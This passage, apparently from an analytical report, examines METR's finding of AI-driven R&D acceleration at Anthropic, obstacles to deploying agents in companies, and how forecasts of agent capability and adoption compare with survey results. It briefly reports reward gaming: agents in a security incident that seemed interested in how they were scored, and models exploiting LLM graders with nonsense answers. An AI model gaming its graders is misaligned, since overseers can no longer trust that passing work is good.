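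METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The public evidence is mainly Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of general capability. Scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

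METR guessed that AI had caused most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%. It could not measure the share, because there is no version of Anthropic without agents to compare against. METR thought other factors had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

METR's conclusion covers only progress on well-specified tasks, the kind a grader can usually check. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) describes the finding more broadly, as Anthropic developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier.

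Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.) If Anthropic were about to run out of training tasks, METR would have been better placed than most to notice. But the company could have plenty of tasks that programs can check and still lack good graders for everything else. Faster progress on well-specified tasks would look the same whether or not it had those graders.

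Readers cannot check the finding about bottlenecks because Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

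An example from August shows how much the public version of a report can leave out. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version of an Anthropic report with one that only METR and the company could read. The public version described a significant speed-up of Anthropic's research from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The restricted version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic considered this estimate more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement was consistent with the central estimate, but readers could have taken it to mean something like 1.3.

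The difference mattered because Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

The pace of progress can double even though agents fail half of their two-to-four-hour tasks at OpenAI, because researchers at an AI developer can run several attempts at once, recognise many of the bad ones and repair the agent's tools themselves. A hospital or a bank has fewer people who can do this, so an AI developer's gains are a poor guide to what the same model would do elsewhere.

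### Obstacles that managers report

Managers in other surveys more often describe obstacles outside the agent itself. About 20% of respondents to McKinsey's August 2026 survey reported running costs as an obstacle, and 75% in an IBM survey reported delays from governance and compliance.

IBM's 75% is much higher than the 20% of Pan and colleagues' respondents who chose compliance or governance as their top challenge. The two groups had different jobs, and a problem that delays a project need not be its biggest one. Pan and colleagues' main results also cover only agents that had reached at least a pilot, so they would leave out a project that a legal department stopped at the start, which a survey of managers could include.

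Costs have probably become more important since 2025. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed said that running a model cost little compared with the experts whose time it saved. According to EconoTimes, the median OpenAI researcher's use of agents in October 2026 would have cost an outside customer $2,400 a day. Over 230 working days, that comes to more than $550,000. For the heaviest tenth of users, the daily figure was at least $23,000.

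Willingness to let agents act alone may have fallen during the summer of 2026. In VentureBeat's surveys, the share of respondents who would let an agent change live systems without review fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. If both surveys had drawn at random from the same population, about 50 answers to each would make chance an unlikely explanation. A bigger concern is that the mix of respondents may have changed. If most were software engineers in July and security staff in August, the share could fall without anyone changing their mind.

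The fall could also be a reaction to the Hugging Face break-in in July. A manager who withdrew an agent's access after reading about it would report a security concern in any survey. But the incident was also partly a problem of rewards, because the agents appeared interested in how they were being scored. A survey can therefore list security and reward design as separate concerns even when they have the same origin.

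### Whether training is the cause

None of these studies traces an agent's failures at work back to its training. If the insurance agent approves a request that it should have sent to a doctor, the error looks the same to the company whatever the cause. The agent's training may have contained too few insurance tasks, or a grader may have rewarded confident decisions over cautious ones. But the company may also have given it an outdated policy, or a database may have returned the wrong patient's record.

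Pan and colleagues' interviews suggest that evaluation limits deployment, since seven teams described incomplete tests and many relied on people for evaluation because they had no quick check. The evidence that training data limits deployment is weaker. Two teams said existing models already met their needs, so they had no reason to train one. Others avoided training because of the effort, which does not show whether better training tasks would have helped them.

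Each explanation predicts something different that a company could look for:

| Possible main cause | What a company would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Too few training tasks | Training on examples of the job makes the agent clearly better at it |
| Faulty rewards | Work passes the automatic checks, but experts reject it |
| Difficult evaluation | Audits find the work is good, but nobody can confirm this quickly enough to rely on it |
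| Integration | The agent succeeds with clean copies of the company's systems and fails with the real ones |
| Security or liability | Managers hold back even where the agent rarely fails, and hold back more where a mistake costs more |
| Running costs | Use grows when prices fall, although the work is no better |

Several of these could be true at once. They also affect one another, because a company that cannot check an agent's work will find it hard to satisfy a regulator or an insurer.

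Comparing departments with and without automatic checks may confuse the effect of the checks with the effect of the agent's training. If programmers delegate much more to agents than the personnel department does, under the same security rules and budget, the checks may be the reason. But developers have also built far more training tasks for programming, with better graders, because a machine can check the answers. An agent might therefore be better at programming even in a company that runs no automatic checks.

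A comparison within programming would avoid much of this difficulty. A company could randomly assign similar repairs to three groups. In the first, the agent works without tests. In the second, it can run the tests and correct its mistakes. In the third, it works without tests, but the reviewer sees the test results afterwards. Experts would then judge every repair without knowing which group it came from.

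If the second group has the best repairs, the agent lacked feedback while working. If the repairs are equally good but reviewers handle the third group faster than the first, the difficulty is in confirming that the work is good. If repairs pass the tests but experts reject them, that would suggest the tests do not match what the company wants. It would not prove that training on similar tests had taught the agent to write such code, but it would justify examining the training.

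Testing whether a shortage of suitable training tasks causes agents to fail requires changing their training. Mercor's experiment with expert-made tasks did this, but it measured the gain on test tasks rather than on a company's daily work. A developer could train one copy of a model on accounting tasks and another on the same number of personnel tasks, then try both copies in both departments of the same companies. If each copy did better in the department it was trained for, a shortage of suitable tasks would be a likely cause of the earlier failures.

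Without a new model, a supplier could test whether liability limits delegation by offering to pay for an agent's mistakes at half of its customers, chosen at random. If those customers delegated more than the rest while the agent's error rate stayed the same, fear of the cost had been limiting how much they delegated.

OpenAI already sorts its researchers' tasks by type and estimated length. If it also marked which of these tasks had an automatic check that the agent could run, it could compare success rates with and without a check for tasks of the same type and length. Both rates would come from the same employees using the same models.

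## Forecasts of agent capability compared with results

Some people expected weak rewards and a lack of data to hold agents back for a decade, while others expected agents to take over AI research by 2027. Many gave numbers and dates, and some of those dates have passed.

### How to score a forecast

Scoring a forecast requires a dated question, a probability, and a source that everyone has agreed in advance will settle the answer. A suitable question is "Will METR report a 50% time horizon above 16 hours by 31 December 2026?" People could argue indefinitely about the answer to a vaguer question, such as "Will agents soon be reliable?", so it can't be used to score a forecast.

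The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so confident mistakes raise the score sharply. Exaggerating a probability also raises the average score. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecaster who gives 70% scores 0.21 on average, and one who gives 100% scores 0.30.

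A forecaster's Brier score is hard to interpret without a baseline. One baseline is to answer 50% to every yes-or-no question, which always scores 0.25. Extrapolating the past trend is often a harder baseline to beat.

### The METR staff poll

In late 2025, a METR researcher informally asked colleagues how long the leading 50% horizon would be by the end of 2026. The longest METR had measured by then was 2 hours 42 minutes, for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. On average, those who replied gave a 68% chance that the horizon would pass 16 hours and a 29% chance that it would pass 32 hours. Only 10 people answered one question and 12 the other, and about half of them were technical researchers.

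The horizon had to double about every 5.2 months to pass 16 hours in time, and every 3.8 months to pass 32. The table gives the mean Brier score over both questions for the poll and three simple baselines. The last two baselines each treat a trend line as certain. One assumes the horizon doubles every seven months, the long-run rate, which gives about 10 hours by the end of 2026. The other assumes it doubles every 109 days, METR's estimate for models since 2024 on its original tasks, which gives about 36 hours.

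| Horizon at the end of 2026 | Staff poll | Always 50% | Seven-month doubling | 109-day doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 32 hours | 0.30 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Between 16 and 32 hours | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Below 16 hours | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The top row looks most likely. Faisal reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means roughly 40 hours, the poll scores 0.30, slightly worse than always forecasting 50%.

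A 109-day doubling time would have earned a perfect score, but METR published that estimate only in January 2026. A four-month doubling time, another common figure, predicts about 28 hours and scores 0.50. The long-run trend predicted growth that was far too slow, although there was reason to expect trend lines to overshoot, because Nguyen and Fithian's analysis suggests that part of the early growth came easily.

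A score of 0.30 is also weak evidence of poor judgement. Even if 68% and 29% had been the correct probabilities, the expected score would have been 0.21. The questions are closely linked too, since any horizon above 32 hours is above 16.

The staff saw about a 40% chance that no comparable measure would exist to settle the questions, because METR had too few tasks longer than eight hours. That worry was partly justified, since the November figure comes from a new set of tasks. Whether it still counts as the same measure is a matter of judgment.

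The true horizon could also be quite different from the reported one. If human times are consistently off by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3, a reported horizon of 40 hours could mean a true one of 17 or 92. This would not change the formal result, because the poll was about what METR would report. But if the true horizon were 17 hours, the staff would have judged the pace of progress well, and their score based on that figure would be 0.09.

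### Cotra's forecast and its correction

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted the length of tasks that the leading model would be able to complete half the time by the end of the year. The length was then about five hours, and extending the trend since 2019 gave a little under 20 hours. Cotra chose a median of 24 hours because recent growth might have been faster than that trend. The 20th percentile was around 15 hours and the 80th around 40.

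By 5 March, Cotra (2026) considered this forecast much too conservative, as explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR had estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The model had solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. Cotra no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. Cotra's new guess was a horizon of over 100 hours, if it could still be measured.

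So far, the January forecast looks more accurate than the correction. A 40-hour horizon is at the upper end of Cotra's original range, about 0.7 doublings above the median. Reaching 100 hours would take another 1.3 doublings, or nearly five months at the reported pace of one doubling every 3.6 months. Models newer than GPT-6 Astra may already have longer horizons, but they would need an unusually large jump to reach 100 hours by the end of December.

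The correction relied heavily on one noisy measurement. Cotra acknowledged that the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from about 5 to 66 hours. METR's estimate fell to about 7 hours when METR excluded its public tasks.

Cotra also doubted that hours would remain a useful unit. Several people can't usefully share debugging one failing test, but they can divide a month-long project into parts. If most year-long projects are collections of tasks that take a few weeks, agents that reliably complete 80-hour tasks might manage projects of any size. Cotra thought this probably wouldn't work completely, because dividing up a six-month project cleanly might take two months.

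In March, Cotra already thought agents could handle more than 100 hours of work if the specification was precise enough, as with writing a compiler. The translation of Bun in July supports this. A forecast in hours therefore has to include how precisely the tasks are specified.

### The milestones in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, describes how AI agents might speed up AI research until they far surpass people. In the scenario, a coding agent scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports, by mid-2025.

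The best score was about 64% when the scenario came out and about 75% that August, according to comments in a thread that tdo started. By then, agents had made roughly half of the expected gain. In November 2025, Anthropic reported about 81% for Claude Opus 4.5, which was still below the milestone.

The scenario was further off on time horizons. One of its charts shows the 80% horizon doubling faster each time and reaching four hours at the end of 2025. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, and Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had one of just over an hour.

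One of the scenario's authors replied in tdo's thread that progress did seem slower than in *AI 2027*, and that it was reasonable to judge the team on this curve. But the curve was a simplified version of the team's model. The author thought GPT-5's result did not strongly contradict the full model's central path, which reaches a superhuman coder in March 2027, a date that has not yet arrived.

A scenario is also hard to score because it is a single path with no probabilities attached. If it contains dozens of dated details, some will almost certainly be wrong, even if it is the most likely path. The author who replied had personally expected slower progress than the scenario described, even at the start.

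Other forecasts from 2025 overestimated or underestimated progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) reported having seen reasonably compelling arguments that much larger reinforcement learning runs could bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, and no model passed eight hours until Opus 4.6, half a year later. A commenter in tdo's thread had predicted that models would fall behind even the slow trend before they reached tasks of 8 to 16 hours. Opus 4.6 reached that range well ahead of the slow trend.

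### Predictions that training would hold agents back

In the October 2025 podcast episode *AGI is still a decade away*, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Dwarkesh Patel that this would be the "decade of agents" rather than the year of agents. He meant agents that could work like an employee or an intern, and he thought the agents available then lacked several abilities, such as continuing to learn on the job.

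Karpathy also criticised sparse rewards, comparing reinforcement learning to "sucking supervision through a straw". He warned that agents learn to exploit language models that grade their steps, and described a model that got full marks for solutions that trailed off into nonsense syllables.

These criticisms describe real weaknesses, but the forecast runs until about 2035 and has no agreed test. Karpathy's standard is close to the one Epoch AI uses for its own staff, and no agent had met Epoch's standard by November 2026. However, an agent that translates half a million lines of code under one engineer's supervision already does more than most interns could.

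Patel had made a similar case in June 2025, in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, which doubted predictions that reliable computer-use agents would arrive by the end of 2026. He argued that an agent learning to use a computer might have to work for two hours before anyone could score the result, and that there was no large collection of recorded computer use comparable to the text that language models learn from.

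In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November 2026, Patel predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. A major reason for the change was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics.

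Mathematics also has the best graders, since a computer can check every line of a proof. Rapid progress in mathematics is good evidence that reinforcement learning can go much further than sceptics thought when the reward is sound, but it is weaker evidence about jobs where the work can't be checked this way. Marcus raises this objection to the excitement about Anthropic's Mythos model in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, arguing that the model's techniques probably work best in fields such as coding and mathematics. AI research falls in between, because a program can measure whether a new training method is faster but not whether a proposed project is worth a year's work.

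Ege Erdil, one of the researchers who estimated the computing cost of training tasks, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. That forecast will score 0.64 if this happens and 0.04 if it doesn't. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. Patel's new dates came without probabilities, so nobody can score them the same way.

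Another forecaster predicted in early 2026 that growth would slow for lack of computing power. Developers had been rapidly increasing the computing power they used for reinforcement learning, which they could do only while it was a small share of the total. The forecaster expected that it would become a large share, probably in 2026 or 2027, and that horizons would then go back to doubling about every seven months. At that pace, horizons would have grown from Opus 4.5's 5 hours 20 minutes to 17 or 18 hours by November 2026. The reported figure is more than twice that, so the slowdown had not happened by then, though it still could in 2027.

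None of this tests whether a lack of good graders delays other kinds of work, because METR's horizons come from tasks with clear answers.

### Naam's comparison with work inside companies

On 21 November, Naam, an author and investor, argued that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what agents can do in real work. Naam compared the 80% horizons implied by internal data from OpenAI and Google with two sets of forecasts. The hours below follow from Naam's ratios.

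| 80% horizon | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| On employees' tasks | 12 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Estimated from METR's data, same models | 6.6 hours (33 times as long) | 6.2 hours (41 times) |
| In *AI 2027* | 22 hours (111 times) | 17 hours (114 times) |

Naam also gives ratios of 133 and 177, but the ratios of 33 and 41 are fairer. The higher ratios use an estimate for the most capable model available on 1 September rather than for the models each company was using.

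Naam's 6.6-hour horizon was converted from models' scores on an index of general capability, not measured by METR, so even those ratios do not compare two measurements. METR's data gave Opus 4.6 an 80% horizon of just over an hour, about five times OpenAI's internal figure. That ratio is probably too low, because OpenAI's staff were using newer models by October. If GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon were a tenth of its 50% horizon, as it was for Opus 4.6, it would be about four hours, or 20 times OpenAI's figure.

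METR times people who are new to a project, so its hours may also not be comparable with OpenAI's. If OpenAI's estimates assume someone who knows the project and needs a third of the time, the figure of 33 falls to 11.

The internal horizons are also shorter because some requests are impossible and OpenAI counts only unaided successes. If 15% of requests are impossible, an agent must succeed at 94% of the possible ones to succeed at 80% overall. With a success curve as flat as that of Opus 4.6, the impossible requests would cut the 80% horizon to a tenth of its length, but the 50% horizon only to a little over half. Faisal's adjusted figure for OpenAI is 16 minutes, which would reduce the ratio from 33 to about 25.

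The gap seems smaller at a 50% success rate. OpenAI's October success rates imply a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 10 minutes, so a 40-hour horizon on METR's tasks would be about 18 times as long.

Employees could distort the comparison in the opposite direction by giving agents only the tasks they expect the agents to finish. The internal horizons would then be too long, and the gap across all of a company's work would be even wider.

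METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across the economy, and its estimates for work that involves looking at a computer screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. *Where's my ten minute AGI* gives this variation as probably the most important reason why people still do many ten-minute tasks themselves. Naam's ratios therefore don't prove METR's measurements wrong, but they show that a manager who relied on METR's chart could badly misjudge how long to leave an agent unsupervised.

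Naam finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than in either set of forecasts, and Faisal reports that the gap roughly tripled. This argument about growth is harder to dismiss, because a constant error in METR's human times would not affect the growth rate. Impossible requests would not affect it either, provided their share and the slope of the success curve stay the same.

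The slowdown is milder at 50% reliability. The 50% horizon implied by OpenAI's success rates doubled about every five months between March and October, compared with every 3.6 months on METR's tasks. OpenAI's 80% horizon hardly changed. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate to the others, because its own 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends. OpenAI's two horizons have not followed similar trends, though its researchers' move to longer, higher-level tasks could explain some of the difference.

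### Whether progress is ahead of AI 2027

Eleven days before Naam's article, some of the people behind *AI 2027* had concluded that AI progress was ahead of their scenario. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) started from METR's assessment that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They calculated that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast, which matches 2^0.8. AI research reaches that speed five months later in the scenario. Mowshowitz also reads METR's assessment as putting progress several months ahead of *AI 2027*.

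The group changed its forecasts accordingly. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given a 50% chance of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029. All the members now think one will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

That forecast will be hard to score. The milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI with no human researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. No company is likely to face that choice, and a deliberate slowdown would void the forecast. It would be easier to check whether Anthropic's capability index rises at least three times as fast in 2027 as it did before October 2025.

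The five-month lead also depends on uncertain inputs. The 80% share is METR's guess, and METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of 1.3 or 3. With those speed-ups, the same calculation gives an AI-driven speed-up of 1.2 or 2.4, respectively. The lower figure would fit Ryan Greenblatt's much more cautious forecast, which Mowshowitz reports as a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

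Naam and Lifland's group could both be right, because Naam's figures measure how often agents at OpenAI and Google finish a task alone, while METR estimated how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Agents could therefore be less reliable than in *AI 2027* while research moves faster. Naam also discusses another possible explanation, that Anthropic is far ahead of the other two companies.

Anthropic could help settle this by publishing its agents' success rates by task length, as OpenAI does. If the agents' 80% horizon on employees' tasks were also a few minutes, that would suggest research can speed up without reliable agents. If it were several hours, the data from OpenAI and Google would be a poor guide to what the best agents can do.

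## Forecasts of agent adoption compared with results

No measure of agent adoption is as widely accepted as METR's chart is for capability. In surveys published in 2026, the share of organisations using agents ranges from about a fifth to four-fifths, so a forecast of 40% for this year would be right by one survey and badly wrong by another.

### What each survey counts

McKinsey, a consulting firm, asks people each year whether their organisation is scaling agents in at least one business function, such as IT or finance. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports that 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue said yes, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%.

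KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, found a higher figure in its survey of leaders of large American companies. *AI Agents Enterprise Adoption Hits 62%, KPMG Survey* (Blake, 2026) reports that 62% of companies were "deploying or developing" agents in the third quarter of 2026. That figure would include companies still building their first agent.

The highest adoption figure comes from a survey by Genpact, which runs business processes for other companies. EconoTimes' *Genpact Survey Finds AI Use Far Exceeds Financial Tracking* reports that 79% of respondents had agents in production, but only 20% said their organisations used them broadly and consistently across functions. Genpact's research lead told Newsweek that respondents could count chatbots as agents.

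The lowest figure comes from the technology advisory firm Gartner. *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* reports that 17% of organisations had deployed agents and more than 60% expected to do so within two years. Gartner collected these answers in May and June 2025 (Gartner, 2025). In its next survey, described in *CIO Planning for 2027* (Gartner, 2026), 37% of respondents had deployed agents.

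| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genpact, 2026 | 2,005 senior decision-makers at companies with revenue of at least $1 billion | Agents in production, possibly including chatbots | 79% |
| Genpact, 2026 | The same people | Broad and consistent use across functions | 20% |
| KPMG, third quarter of 2026 | Leaders of US companies with revenue of at least $1 billion | Deploying or developing agents | 62% |
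| McKinsey, 2026 | People at organisations with revenue above $1 billion | Scaling agents in at least one function | 40% |
| McKinsey, 2026 | People at smaller organisations | Scaling agents in at least one function | 22% |
| Gartner, 2026 | Chief information officers (CIOs) and other technology executives | Agents deployed | 37% |
| Gartner, mid-2025 | 2,501 CIOs and other technology executives | Agents deployed | 17% |

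The 79% and 20% figures come from the same Genpact respondents, so differences in definition alone can explain almost the whole range. All four companies sell advice or services to businesses adopting AI, and they have little reason to choose a strict definition.

### Official statistics

Government surveys are larger and more representative, but most of them don't measure agent use. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 19.8% of American firms were using AI in at least one business function in early May 2026, as were 37% of firms with at least 250 employees. The survey question covers any kind of AI used in the previous two weeks, so a firm with a hundred agents is counted the same way as one that used a chatbot to improve an advertisement.

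Official business surveys are unlikely to measure agent adoption separately soon. Learn Laws' *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey* (2026) describes revisions the Bureau proposed in September, which would add regular questions about generative AI and jobs but not about agents. Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) uses a single category for "virtual agents or chat bots", which 28.2% of AI-using firms reported.

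The UK's official figure for agent use is old. It comes from *AI Adoption Research* (2026), for which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology surveyed 3,500 firms with at least five employees by telephone between February and May 2025. About 16% used AI, and 7% of those used or were piloting agents, which is about 1% of all the firms. In follow-up interviews, few people had heard the term "agentic AI" and very few could define it. The highest rate of agent use was in a group made up of farming, mining, manufacturing and energy firms, so some respondents may have had ordinary automation in mind.

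The Census Bureau's figures also show how much the wording of a survey question can matter. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked whether firms used AI "in producing goods or services". Growth figures in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a note for the Federal Reserve (Allen, 2026), imply a rate of about 9.6% in September 2025 under that wording. By the end of the year, with the new wording, the rate was about 18%. A forecast that the rate would reach 15% by the end of 2025 was therefore right under the new wording but would probably have been wrong under the old one.

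Allen also compares the 18% with a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of senior executives, which found that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of American firms but employ 56% of workers, and they are the most likely to use AI. Allen thinks the different weight the two surveys give to large firms probably explains a considerable share of the gap.

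Later Census data give a rough estimate of that share. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, analysed answers from about 117,000 businesses. When they weighted firms by employment, the adoption rate rose from 18% to 32%, which closes 14 of the 60 percentage points between the two surveys. Some of the remaining gap may come from who answered. About a tenth of Census respondents don't know whether their firm uses AI, while senior executives may know more or feel pressure to report using it.

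### One forecast in two versions

The consulting firm Deloitte predicted in its full article that 25% of companies using generative AI would launch pilots or proofs of concept of agents in 2025, growing to 50% in 2027. In its November 2024 press release, Deloitte (2024) described the same forecast differently, predicting that 25% would "deploy AI agents" in 2025.

eMarketer's *Enterprise AI adoption lags as strategy gaps slow deployments* reports that, in a later Deloitte survey of technology leaders, 38% said their organisations were piloting agents and 11% had them in production. These figures are consistent with the article but not with the press release.

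The press release's 25% forecast covered only companies that use generative AI, and the survey that found 11% may have included others, but this difference can't explain the gap. The two figures would match only if 44% of organisations used generative AI, and nearly nine in ten of McKinsey's respondents report regular use of AI. If Deloitte ran its survey well before the end of the year, many companies could still have put agents into production afterwards and changed the result.

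KPMG's *Agent Deployment Accelerates as Organizations Build Confidence Through Early Wins* (2025) supports the opposite conclusion about the press release's forecast. It reports that 42% of organisations had deployed at least some agents by September 2025, up from 11% two quarters earlier, but KPMG surveyed only large companies. Among British firms that used AI, 7% were using or piloting agents in spring 2025, far below even the version of the forecast that counted pilots.

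### Scoring the dated forecasts

The table gives a verdict on Deloitte's forecasts, on a series from Gartner, and on a statement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

| Forecast | Due | Verdict on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Altman: the first agents may "join the workforce" | End of 2025 | Too vague |
| Deloitte: 25% of companies using generative AI pilot agents | End of 2025 | Met |
| Deloitte: 25% of them deploy agents | End of 2025 | Missed on Deloitte's own survey, met on KPMG's |
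| Deloitte: 50% of them pilot or deploy agents | 2027 | Not yet due |
| Gartner: 40% of business applications include agents | End of 2026 | Due within weeks, with no agreed way to count |
| Gartner: companies cancel over 40% of agent projects | End of 2027 | Not yet due |
| Gartner: 33% of business applications include agents | 2028 | Not yet due |
| Gartner: agents make 15% of daily work decisions | 2028 | Not yet due, and too vague |

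Altman wrote in January 2025 that the first agents might join the workforce that year and "materially change the output of companies". Fortune (2025) reported the part about agents joining the workforce. Newport, in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, quotes both parts and calls the prediction bold.

The first half of the forecast was easy to satisfy, since a single agent doing useful work at one company would arguably have been enough, and many companies reported more than that. The second half has no threshold. McKinsey's surveys give little sign of a broad change, as 37% of respondents in 2026 credited AI with any effect on their organisation's operating profit, about the same as in 2025. However, this measure concerns profit rather than output and covers all AI rather than only agents.

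The word "may" also makes it impossible to calculate a Brier score for Altman's sentence, because someone who gave the event a 10% chance and someone who gave it 90% could both have written it.

### Gartner's forecasts

In June 2025, Gartner (2025) predicted that companies would cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. Whether the forecast proves correct will depend on which projects count. Suppose companies had 100 projects under way when Gartner made the forecast and cancel 45 of them by the end of 2027. The cancellation rate for those projects would be 45%, above the forecast's 40%. If the companies also start 200 better-planned projects in that period and cancel 50 of them, counting all 300 projects would lower the rate to 32%, and the forecast would be wrong.

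Gartner's forecast that 40% of projects will be cancelled is also less pessimistic than it sounds. Deloitte's article cites a finding that only 30% of generative AI pilots reach full production. Losing 40% of projects would be a fairly good result by comparison, although a pilot can also linger for years without being cancelled. Gartner could also contribute to the cancellations it predicts, because it now advises CIOs to end any AI investment that hasn't demonstrated business value within 90 days.

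Gartner's forecasts for agents in business software are hard to reconcile. In June 2025, it expected 33% of business applications to include agentic AI by 2028, up from less than 1% in 2024. Two months later, Gartner (2025) predicted that 40% would include "task-specific" agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5%. If those agents count as agentic AI, the August forecast implies that adoption will reach the 2028 figure at least a year early. The August press release later gives the figure as "up to 40%", which any result from zero to 40% would satisfy.

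Checking the 2026 forecast would require a list of business applications and a test for what counts as an agent. The choice of test would greatly affect the count, because Gartner says vendors engage in "agent washing", renaming chatbots and older automation as agents. In June 2025 it estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling agents had real ones. Even a reliable count would measure what software companies offer rather than whether customers use it, so it would include an application whose agent every customer had switched off.

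Gartner forecasts that agents will make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions by 2028, but it does not define a decision. An agent that handles 1,000 refund requests could be counted as making 1,000 decisions, or as applying one decision that a manager made when writing the refund policy. The percentage would also depend on whether choosing which file to open counts as a decision. Unless Gartner publishes a definition before 2028, nobody will be able to tell whether the forecast was right.

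### What companies expected and what happened

Companies also make forecasts when surveys ask about their plans. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's total employment over the next year. Tinkoff and colleagues report that this was about double the share who now say such a reduction happened, which implies a share of about 16%. Among 2026 respondents, the share expecting cuts rose to 39%. If they overestimate by the same factor, about 20% will report cuts next year.

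McKinsey may have surveyed different people each time, so the comparison is between two groups, not between each person's forecast and its outcome. Other surveys found even fewer cuts. In Genpact's survey, 92% of respondents with agents in production said their headcount had stayed roughly level or grown. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports AI-related reductions in employment at only 2% of American firms, most of which are small. These figures could miss firms that reduce hiring instead of dismissing anyone. The Census Bureau has proposed a question about AI's effect on new employees, which would help identify such firms.

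Agent deployment has fallen short of plans by a similar proportion. In Gartner's mid-2025 survey, 17% of organisations had deployed agents and another 42% planned to within 12 months, which would have brought the total to 59%. In the next survey the total was 37%, a rise of 20 percentage points, or a little under half the planned increase.

In the newer survey, another 34% plan to deploy agents within 12 months, which Gartner says would effectively double the rate of deployment. If half of them do, the rate will be about 54% in the second half of 2027. That would just meet the stricter version of Deloitte's forecast for 2027, though the forecast covers a different population.

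Some plans have been more reliable. Allen reports that at the start of 2025 about 9% of American firms expected to be using AI within six months, and by the end of June about that share were. But the Census question covered only six months, and a firm could fulfil its plan just by using a chatbot. Deploying an agent takes more money and requires more people to agree. Halving companies' stated plans is a reasonable rule of thumb for agents, but it is based on only two comparisons.

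### How to write a forecast that someone can score

A forecast of adoption could look like this:

*In the first Census Bureau survey of December 2027, at least 15% of US firms with 250 or more employees will answer yes to this question: "In the last two weeks, did this business use software that chose and carried out several steps of a routine task without a person approving each step?" Probability: 60%.*

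The Bureau would have to add the question, and the 15% and 60% figures are only illustrations. Each part of the wording prevents a problem that has affected an existing survey or forecast.

The question describes what the software does and avoids the word "agent", which few British managers understood and which vendors apply to chatbots. The forecast also specifies which organisations it covers. Deloitte's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026) reports that 15% of organisations have scaled up multi-agent systems that work across functions, but Deloitte surveyed only organisations that were at least piloting agents. If 40% of all organisations were doing that, the share of all organisations with such systems would be 6%.

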